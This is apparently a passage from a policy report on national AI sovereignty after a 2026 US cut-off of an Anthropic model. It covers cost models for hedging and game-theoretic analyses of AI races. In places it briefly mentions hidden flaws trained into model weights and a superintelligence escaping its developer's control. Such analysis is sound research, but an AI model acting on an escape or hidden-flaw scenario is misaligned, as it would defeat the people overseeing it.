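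The order also hurt Washington. The administration's AI plan aimed to spread American AI around the world, and Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) describes the order as setting fire to that strategy. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did and that American controls can't reach them. Every cut-off gives customers another reason to leave, so a host state that wants to keep its leverage should use it rarely. However, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate. Washington also doesn't have to debate such an order beforehand. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank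 RUSI, describes decisions about access moving out of open politics and into national security, where outsiders have less chance to object.

The EU and Britain announced their sovereignty programmes before the shutdown order, so the shutdown did not cause them. The EU launched its "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June, and Britain published its hardware plan on 8 June, four days before the order. Both governments already feared dependence. The shutdown gave them an example to point to and made it easier to ask for more money.

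### China's draft controls

A country that switches from American to Chinese models becomes dependent on a different government. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but the draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Washington did nearly the reverse in June, when it took away foreigners' right to use American models even though the models themselves were not moved abroad.

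Technology that developers have published as open source or in papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the rules was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

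Nothing changes immediately for a foreign government that has a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. But Beijing could refuse or delay even a simplified licence for the next model, and the best American open-weight model is much further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. The ministry may grant nearly all licences, but a government that relies on free Chinese models as insurance should now assume the supply could stop.

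### Five national programmes

States have answered the fear of dependence in very different ways, partly because they mean different things by sovereignty. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge, defines it as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. Both a supercomputer and a good regulator would count under this definition. The table lists the public money five governments have announced and what they seem to want from it. The sums cover different things over different periods, so they can't be used to rank the programmes by effort.

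| | Public money announced | Main aim | How close to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | £1.1 billion for hardware; £500 million investment fund | Chips, a national supercomputer, British start-ups | A fallback, with hopes of leading in a few niches |
| **European Union** | €20 billion for "AI gigafactories" (2025), since scaled down | Large data centres and more chip production | Frontier hopes at first, now mainly capacity |
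| **South Korea** | About 530 billion won ($390 million) for national models | General models at 95% of the leaders' performance | A close follower |
| **India** | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | Cheap computing, Indian-language models, wide use | A fallback |
| **United Arab Emirates** | No single published total | Very large data centres; open-weight models | A host for frontier computing, a follower in models |

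Most of Britain's £1.1 billion for AI hardware will go on a new national supercomputer. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £750 million for it, including £400 million for next-generation chips. The government promises to spend £150 million of that on novel chips from start-ups and British designers, so that they have a customer before they have a finished product. The plan also includes a new investment fund led by the Silicon Valley investors Playground Global. The full plan, the technology ministry's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (DSIT, 2026), doesn't pay for a general-purpose frontier model. At about $1 billion, the supercomputer would cost roughly a fortieth as much as a one-gigawatt data centre.

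The separate £500 million fund, Sovereign AI, invests in British companies. Its *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) acknowledges that Britain can't outspend larger economies and should concentrate on fields where it could win. One of the fund's companies, Cosine, is training a coding model, Lumen Sovereign, due in late 2026. BT, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and others are helping to shape the model, and the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presents it as the British answer to the Fable 5 shutdown. If it works, British banks and defence firms would have a coding model that Washington couldn't switch off, which would be valuable even if the model were some way behind the best.

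In February 2025 the European Commission promised €20 billion for gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and said that companies would train very large models in them. It has since cut the plan back and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act, according to AI Frontiers, which doubts that subsidies alone could pay for a European frontier programme. Europe would also need expertise, since Meta is investing $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

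South Korea comes closest to a declared attempt at the frontier. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, and gave them chips, data and money to build general-purpose models from scratch. It planned to drop the weaker teams at regular reviews. The target is 95% of the performance of leading models, so the programme aims to follow the leaders closely, and the teams will have to keep improving as the leaders do. The budget is comparable to what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research in a year.

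India has chosen a different goal. Its IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips and supports models for Indian languages. When Narendra Modi hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, he built it around "impact", meaning fair access, climate resilience and inclusive growth, and said little about frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) explains that countries in India's position worry less about AI becoming too powerful than about a few rich nations keeping the benefits. Countries like India want assured access, which they could buy from a supplier they trusted.

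The United Arab Emirates has the money and energy that Europe lacks. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Its state-backed institutes publish open-weight models such as Falcon, and Gulf funds own shares in American labs. But the campus needs American chips, which the Emirati company building it can import only with Washington's permission. The UAE could end up with some of the largest data centres in the world while depending on America more than it did before.

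None of these governments is paying for a programme on the American scale. South Korea is trying to stay close behind the frontier with models built at home, and the UAE wants to host models built by others. Most of what Britain and India are buying, and much of what the EU is buying, would serve as a fallback.

### Build, buy or hedge

A rough calculation helps explain why so many governments build only a fallback. Take a middle-sized rich country that pays $1 billion a year for American models. Let *q* be the chance that, in a given year, it loses access to them for long enough to do serious harm. Suppose the loss would cost $20 billion if the country had nothing else ready, and $4 billion if its offices and companies could switch to open-weight models on domestic machines. Both loss figures are invented for illustration.

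Keeping such a fallback takes a data centre. At Epoch AI's prices for a one-gigawatt site, one of 100 megawatts would cost $3.8 billion up front and $90 million a year to operate, or about $0.9 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. The government could also train a follower model of its own for another $0.5 billion a year, and this might reduce the loss from a cut-off to $3 billion, because the country could go on improving it. A full frontier programme might cost $30 billion a year and remove the loss entirely. The expected cost of each choice is its certain cost plus *q* times the loss, in billions of dollars a year:

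| Choice | Certain cost | Loss if cut off | *q* = 2% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only | 1.0 | 20 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Buy, with an open-weight fallback | 1.9 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Buy, with a fallback and a follower model | 2.4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Build at the frontier | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The fallback costs $0.9 billion and saves $16 billion in a cut-off, so it is worth having once *q* is above 0.9/16, or a little under 6%. A frontier programme is far from worthwhile as insurance. At *q* = 10%, it would have to recover more than nine-tenths of its $30 billion cost from customers to be a better choice than the fallback. A state that builds at the frontier must either expect large revenues or fear something worse than losing its supplier, such as a rival's decisive lead.

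*q* is hard to estimate. In the few years that companies have sold frontier models, Washington has cut off paying customers once, for 19 days, and left other good models on sale. That is much milder than the cut-off in the calculation. But a host state is most likely to withhold models in a crisis, when its customers need them most, and a yearly average hides this. A government that expects to disagree with Washington over a war or a trade deal should assume both a higher probability of a cut-off and a higher loss from it.

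How much a user loses by relying on a fallback model also depends on who the user is. A tax office could probably manage with a model three months behind the frontier. Open models lag further behind in hacking skills, and a security agency with an old model may face attackers with a new one. Such an agency has more to gain from guaranteed early access to new models than from a national chatbot, and AI Frontiers faults European leaders for not having negotiated that access. Leicht thinks Chinese open models carry "relatively little risk" for some uses, since the user can run them without any connection to China. But nobody can yet inspect weights well enough to be sure that a developer has not trained in a hidden flaw.

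The follower model looks like a poor purchase in the table because it adds $0.5 billion to the bill and saves only $1 billion in a cut-off, so it breaks even at *q* = 50%. This assumes that others keep releasing good models for free. If they stopped, the fallback would become outdated, and the loss from a cut-off might rise from $4 billion to $10 billion. The follower would then save $7 billion and break even at a *q* of about 7%. So the best argument for South Korea's contest may be that free Chinese models could disappear. But followers have relied partly on the leaders' papers and outputs, so they might fall behind too if the leaders stopped sharing them.

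An embargo on chips would stop new deliveries to home-built data centres, although the machines already installed would go on working.

Some governments may be able to lower *q* itself. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make parts of the chip supply chain, and Britain has much of the world's expertise in testing models. AI Frontiers suggests that these countries coordinate, and that Europe build data centres for American labs to rent. Anthropic had so little computing power in May 2026 that it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity belonging to xAI, a competitor. A lab that relied on European machines and customers would lobby hard against a cut-off. It is less certain that Washington would listen, since in June it acted against one of its own leading companies within hours, despite the obvious harm to American exports.

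### Revenue, domestic politics and prestige

Governments also build AI to make money. In a speech at RUSI on 28 April 2026, Britain's Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the market for AI chips would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion. That share is hypothetical until someone explains which chips British firms would sell and to whom. Kendall also complained that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure*. She said that sovereignty did not mean isolation.

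A country seeking revenue usually specialises, because it earns more from one component that everyone needs than from a complete set of second-rate ones. Much of the gain from AI may also go to those who use it well. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), published by Tony Blair's institute, says that countries that deploy AI quickly across their economies will gain a lasting advantage. A country can do that with bought models, but it gives up the supplier's profit, and IPPR fears that those gains will flow overseas.

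States have spent heavily on nuclear weapons even though the weapons earn no revenue. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models to explain why. In the security model, a state builds a bomb because a rival has one or threatens it in some other way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians who would gain from a bomb talk up the threat and win support for building one. His example was India, which waited ten years after China's first test and then exploded a device in 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government was unpopular. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb as a symbol of a modern great power, much as new states want an airline or an Olympic team. Sagan thought this model explained France best, because other allies shared French leaders' doubts that America would defend them but never built a bomb.

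The security model fits the United States and China best, to the extent that either is racing at all. It also fits Europe's need for cyber defence, although Europe's immediate worry is that an ally will refuse to supply it. Governments had the same worry in earlier disputes over satellite launches and nuclear fuel, but the closest parallel is France's doubts about its ally. AI Frontiers compares access to American AI with the nuclear umbrella, America's promise to protect its allies with its own weapons, and warns that both may have drawbacks for those who depend on them.

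Domestic politics explains much of what happened in Britain in the autumn of 2026. At the end of September, technology executives asked the government for £20 billion, about 18 times the size of the hardware plan, and warned of lost resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). In October George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, which is involved in Lumen Sovereign, said that Britain needed its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). Later that month the trade body UKAI called for a single national plan in the coming Budget (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). These people may well be right about the risk, but they would also receive some of the money, so their agreement is weaker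 evidence than it seems.

The campaign often appealed to national standing. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government's own science advisers warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer". Being a good customer is not obviously bad, and Britain buys most of its aircraft and medicines from abroad, but the phrase is hurtful because it suggests a lesser kind of country. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (Caithness Business, 2026), which carries the official account of Kendall's speech, describes Britain as "on the cusp of a technological British renaissance".

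South Korea's contest between well-known national companies is partly about prestige, like fielding an Olympic team, although Seoul also has hard security reasons to want its own models. Abu Dhabi's campus fits the norms model too, since the Emirates could buy all the AI that their own population needs. India has instead sought standing by hosting the summit and trying to establish that a country earns respect by using AI widely rather than by having the largest model. In Sagan's account, norms can also lead states to give weapons up. Ukraine surrendered the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil partly because by the 1990s a respectable new state was expected to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No comparable norm makes it respectable for a large country to do without frontier AI.

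Most programmes serve several of these motives at once, and officials have good reason to describe all of them as security concerns. One way to separate the motives is to ask what a government would do if it had a guarantee of access to foreign AI that it trusted. A ministry that feared being cut off could buy from abroad instead of building at home. Companies that want public contracts would still ask for them, and a leader who wanted a national model for prestige would still want one.

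## When racing is a state's best reply

A state can have good reasons to want its own frontier AI and still do better by developing it slowly, because a hurried programme might end in disaster. Researchers have built formal models of this choice since 2013. The models share much of their mathematics but reach conflicting conclusions, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions about payoffs.

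### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that most later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, and if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

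A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival's victory. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Each team gains by being slightly less careful than the others, so they all cut precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Two teams with full enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. With five teams at full enmity, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

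These numbers are so high because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. At full enmity, a team that is going to lose the race has nothing more to fear from a disaster. The model also gives teams no option to stop racing. It therefore explains how competition leads teams that are already racing to take fewer precautions, but not whether a state should race at all.

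### Two countries and one AGI

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a choice two countries each make between steady development and accelerated development, which puts less effort into managing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B*, which it might gain by adopting the leader's AGI. If either country accelerates, both lose the same amount, *c*, because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war. The countries are equally likely to be first if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the steady country has a lower chance, *x*.

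Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter. A country's average payoffs are then:

| What happens | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay steady | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. Being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 2, and when *c* is above 2 it is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

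If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 2 in both columns, and would be for any *c*, because the rival has already imposed the whole shared cost on both countries and a second hasty programme adds nothing to it. In this model, no danger, however great, would make a country hold back while its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two hasty programmes were more dangerous than one.

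Countries can also change their minds, so a second version of the game repeats until AGI arrives, which has probability *h* in each round. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, repetition helps only when steady development earns more in the meantime. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 10%, steady development would have to earn at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. That seems optimistic, since a country that moves faster will usually have better products to sell.

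Punishment works better. Under a grim trigger strategy, both countries stay steady until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. For simplicity, suppose that interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that cheats gains its advantage of 2 only if AGI arrives in that round, which has probability *h*, but it is certain to bring about the cost *c* eventually. Restraint therefore lasts if *c* is greater than 2*h*. With *c* = 1, the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game restraint holds as long as *h* is below one half.

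In practice, a round lasts as long as it takes to catch a state cheating. If inspectors need a year and AGI might well arrive within that year, the threat of punishment hardly deters cheating. Abraham and colleagues keep *h* constant, but it would probably rise as research advanced. Restraint would then be weakest just before AGI, and states that expected restraint to collapse might abandon it earlier.

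### Racing or pausing near superintelligence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. It keeps the idea of enmity but calls it winner's advantage, *W*. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if a rival does. The paper's main change is to let a catastrophe be worse than any defeat. In a catastrophe, every state loses *C*, which can be far greater than 1.

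Each state either races, with a safety level *s* of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. The winner's safety level decides whether there is a catastrophe. Writing *s′* for the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

"Pausing" here means taking every precaution while staying in the contest. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so mutual restraint ends with one of them having safe superintelligence. A permanent moratorium would have a different payoff.

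The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the two states, Δ, and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. If both race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

Take equal rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. *B* is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.48. A state racing alone turns even odds into odds of 4.48 to 1, which is an 82% chance of winning. The pausing state has the other 18%. Putting these chances into the formula gives:

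| What happens | A state's payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.6949 − 0.1226*C* | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Only its rival races | 0.1824 − 0.1226*C* | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1 a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At *C* = 4 it does best by copying its rival. At *C* = 10 it does better by pausing even if its rival races, though only slightly.

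Roussel and colleagues derive the exact points at which the best reply changes. There are two thresholds for each state, so four in all. A state should pause beside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × P(lose) − 1

and beside a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × P(lose) − 1

where P(lose) is the state's chance of losing when both do the same thing. For equal rivals, the first threshold is 1/0.15 × 0.7769 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. The second is 0.85/0.15 × 3.4817 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. Setting the payoffs in the table equal to each other leads to the same two values. Both thresholds fall when *W* does, which is why shares in a rival's project might weaken the urge to race.

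Roussel and colleagues call the outcome preemption below 1.59, where both states race, and safe harmony above 8.86, where both pause. Between these values, the states face the trust dilemma, in which mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

The trust dilemma covers a wide range of *C*, and the reassurance a state needs varies greatly across it. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. At *C* = 4 it needs to be 31% sure, and at *C* = 6 only 13%. An inspection system that misses a lot could therefore be enough for two governments that are very afraid of losing control, but useless to two that are only mildly worried.

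### A leader and a laggard

The fourth outcome, subversion, requires unequal rivals. With a gap Δ of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states do the same thing. The leader will pause at any positive *C* if the laggard pauses, and once *C* passes 1.35 if the laggard races. The laggard will still race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches 3.56.

Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. At *C* = 2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which makes the gamble worthwhile. Even knowing that the laggard will race, the leader prefers to pause, because it keeps a 62% chance of a safe win and racing would add its own risk of catastrophe to its rival's. Experiments can test whether people who fall behind gamble this way.

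Once *C* is above 3.56, both states pause without having to trust each other. The leader would pause in any case, and the laggard, knowing that, has no reason to race. With these settings, the trust dilemma disappears when the leader's chance of winning an even contest is more than about 79%. A clear lead therefore removes the mutual suspicion that keeps equal states racing, but it gives the weaker state a reason to take risks that an equal would refuse. In this model, a longer lead makes everyone safer only if the laggard also fears a catastrophe. American policy towards China has tended to assume the benefit without that condition.

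### The numbers behind the thresholds

The 15% risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues call an evidence-based estimate, is a loose reading of several surveys. In one set of results covering over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In an older survey, the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%, and median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5%. The model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous a racing state's AI would be than a pausing state's, and none of these figures measures that. The model also assumes that a state that pauses runs no risk.

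With a 5% risk, the two thresholds for equal rivals become 2.93 and 5.16. With a 30% risk, they become 0.58 and 21.27. Oddly, a greater danger makes a state less willing to pause beside a racing rival. This is because the formulas use 1 − *s* for both the risk of catastrophe and the speed that a state gains by racing, so a state that takes twice the risk gets twice the head start. If racing brought the same speed as in the base case but only a 5% risk, the thresholds would be 6.77 and 32.08, and most leaders would race. The worked figures are therefore best treated as an illustration of how the incentives fit together, and not as a reason for a government to act on how its own estimate of *C* compares with 1.59.

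In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ measures how far luck decides the race. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formula one of the two states always wins. When σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because a state that cuts corners is less confident of getting ahead. The finding that doubt encourages restraint therefore depends on doubt about who will win.

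In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state moves only once, whereas real governments watch each other and adjust. RAND's repeated game shows how much that can matter. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, states would pause until the benefit of further safety work fell below the gain from getting ahead. Their model also leaves out the option of continuing more carefully, which is what most governments say they are doing.

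The race also has more than two players. An American pause would have to bind five competing frontier labs, and some might prefer to race even if the US government did not. In Armstrong's model, going from two teams to five raised the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to leave less room for a moratorium.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people are more worried about losing control of AI. As evidence they cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. This evidence suggests that concern grew in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't establish a value for *C*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March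 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

### Which game is it?

Roussel and colleagues, like RAND, say the type of game depends on the numbers. Other writers think they can tell which game the states are playing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It gives each country a payoff equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety while the other continues always loses by this measure. But the payoff contains no term for a catastrophe, so the risk of one cannot change the result. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a distant one. This may describe how some governments think, but it assumes that misaligned AI is too distant a danger to change a state's best choice, which is the point in dispute.

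Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but the two end up sabotaging each other. Adding new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes to the model makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only once he includes existential risks that accumulate over time. RAND published both papers, yet repeated play harms cooperation in this one and helps it in the other, so relying on repeated play alone would be rash.

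Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, denies that going fast is clearly good, even for a selfish country. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the fullest version of this view. Advocates of racing usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the leading project. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home.

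The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, but its payoff table doesn't quite match that conclusion. The table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and only 1 to each state if both race, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. The 2 and the 0, which is the payoff for racing alone, seem to have been swapped. Once they are switched back, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

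Racing can be rational even in a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman themselves show. They imagine that America has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't. America regards a superintelligence controlled by China as just as bad as one that nobody controls. It therefore builds, because a 10% risk of losing control is smaller than a 20% risk of China building. Holding back would make sense only if America were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

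The argument assumes that states care most about surviving. A leader who also wanted the power, wealth or glory of winning might race even if certain that the rival had stopped. Other people would accept defeat rather than risk everyone's lives. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk an atomic explosion ending humanity. Compton's *C* would have been enormous, while a government that thought subjection as bad as extinction would have a *C* of zero.

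*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a figure for the point at which one game becomes the other. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AGI. He reasoned that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building AGI and using it are the same act, so there is no chance to retaliate. Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

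In the essay's model, the outcome is worth 0 if neither side builds. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −*d*. A state that builds alone always wins the race, but with probability *q* it loses control of its AI, which means doom. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − *q*) − *qd* on average, which is below 0 when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *d*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a trust dilemma once the risk passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's 50% is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

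One reader of the essay objected that winning might be worth far more than this to the people who decide. A leader who would otherwise die of old age could hope that superintelligence would cure ageing. That would make *d* smaller and raise the crossover point. The same applies to any leader who sees a pause as a loss rather than as a world in which nothing happens.

The essay is right that a state's fear of losing doesn't affect the crossover, but it strongly affects how much the state needs to trust its rival. Suppose the risk is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71% sure. So Ash's worry about being left helpless doesn't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still keep two states racing.

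The essay's model is a special case of the one by Roussel and colleagues, with equal rivals, *W* = 1 and no luck in the race. With a 15% risk, its crossover corresponds to a *C* of 2.33 on their scale, compared with 1.59 when σ is 0.1. The upper threshold disappears because a state that pauses while its rival races can no longer win, and so can't prevent a catastrophe. Whether holding back alone is ever sensible therefore depends largely on whether a careful developer can still finish first.

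### Racing at an expected loss

Everyone so far agrees that a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive, or at least no less so, provided that states count it at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees. Two states are close to having AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it before the other does. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the first state to deploy gains its full value, *V*. Otherwise both states suffer ruin, *D*. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

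- for the state that deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other state: −(1 − π)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Suppose π is 0.8, *V* is 4, *D* is 20 and *I* is 1. A state expects to lose 1.8 if it deploys first and 4 if it lets its rival go first. So the state deploys first, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed.

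Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from a *V* of 1.25 to 6.25. If *D* doubles to 40, the top rises to 11.25 and the bottom stays the same. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deployment foolish in more cases but doesn't deter it in any. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

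States that trust their own engineers more than their rival's have an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.75. If *D* is 20, following has an expected loss of 5 and leading has an expected loss of 4, even if the AGI is worth nothing. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan notes that the heads of several American labs have justified racing by saying that others would be less careful.

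All of this follows from the assumption, in the second line of payoffs, that if a state waits, its rival deploys. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 1.8. Two states in the suicide region therefore face something very like a trust dilemma, except that each already expects the other to deploy. Tan more or less accepts this when he says that RAND's model describes states before a race begins, while his describes a race in which the other side's acceleration is the default. In fact, the shared loss cancels out in RAND's table too, so it doesn't affect the choice of a country whose rival has accelerated.

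Tan thus disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether the rival could still be persuaded to stop. Katzke and Futerman better describe a race that has barely started, while Tan better describes its final weeks, if both sides are ready to deploy and neither can check on the other. The size of the catastrophe cannot settle the dispute. A penalty that fell only on the state that deployed unsafe AI would restore some deterrence. But it would have to be twice the loss from global ruin to make states wait as long as a planner acting for both would want, and Tan admits that nobody could put up such a sum.

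If trust is what matters, the next problem is how rivals could slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) addresses this problem.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that giving teams more information about each other's capabilities can increase the risk of disaster, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. In their model, with two teams at full enmity, the risk was 50% when neither team knew its own or the other's capability and 67% when both teams knew both.

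In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager traced much of this result to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They allow for luck by using the same kind of contest formula as Roussel and colleagues. Their measure of decisiveness, *m*, is the inverse of σ and measures how reliably a small lead produces a win. A lead of 0.2 wins 88% of the time at *m* = 10 and 73% of the time at *m* = 5.

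Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each state knows only its own. They find that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are nearly level drastically reduce safety to win. In a highly decisive race, the added danger from close rivals outweighs the reduced danger from distant ones. They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, whatever the states know.

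A state may race because it doesn't know how far its rival has got. American leaders didn't know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as part of the reason the Americans put speed first. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. The more the eventual loser can affect safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state's care protects both and each is tempted to leave the effort to the other. This applies to AI if the country that comes second still deploys a hastily built system of its own. Like Armstrong and colleagues, though, they assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Their findings describe how careful states will be while racing, but a government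 with a high *C* might respond to the same information by stopping.

For the United States and China, the effect of openness depends on what it would reveal. Public test scores put their best models a few months apart at most, and a gap that small tends to make both sides race harder. Figures for computing power, however, show the United States with about seven times as much as China. If chips decide the race, better information about them could persuade both governments that it isn't close, but it wouldn't reassure either one if a stolen model or a clever idea could erase the American advantage.

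## Would shares in a foreign project reduce the drive to build one?

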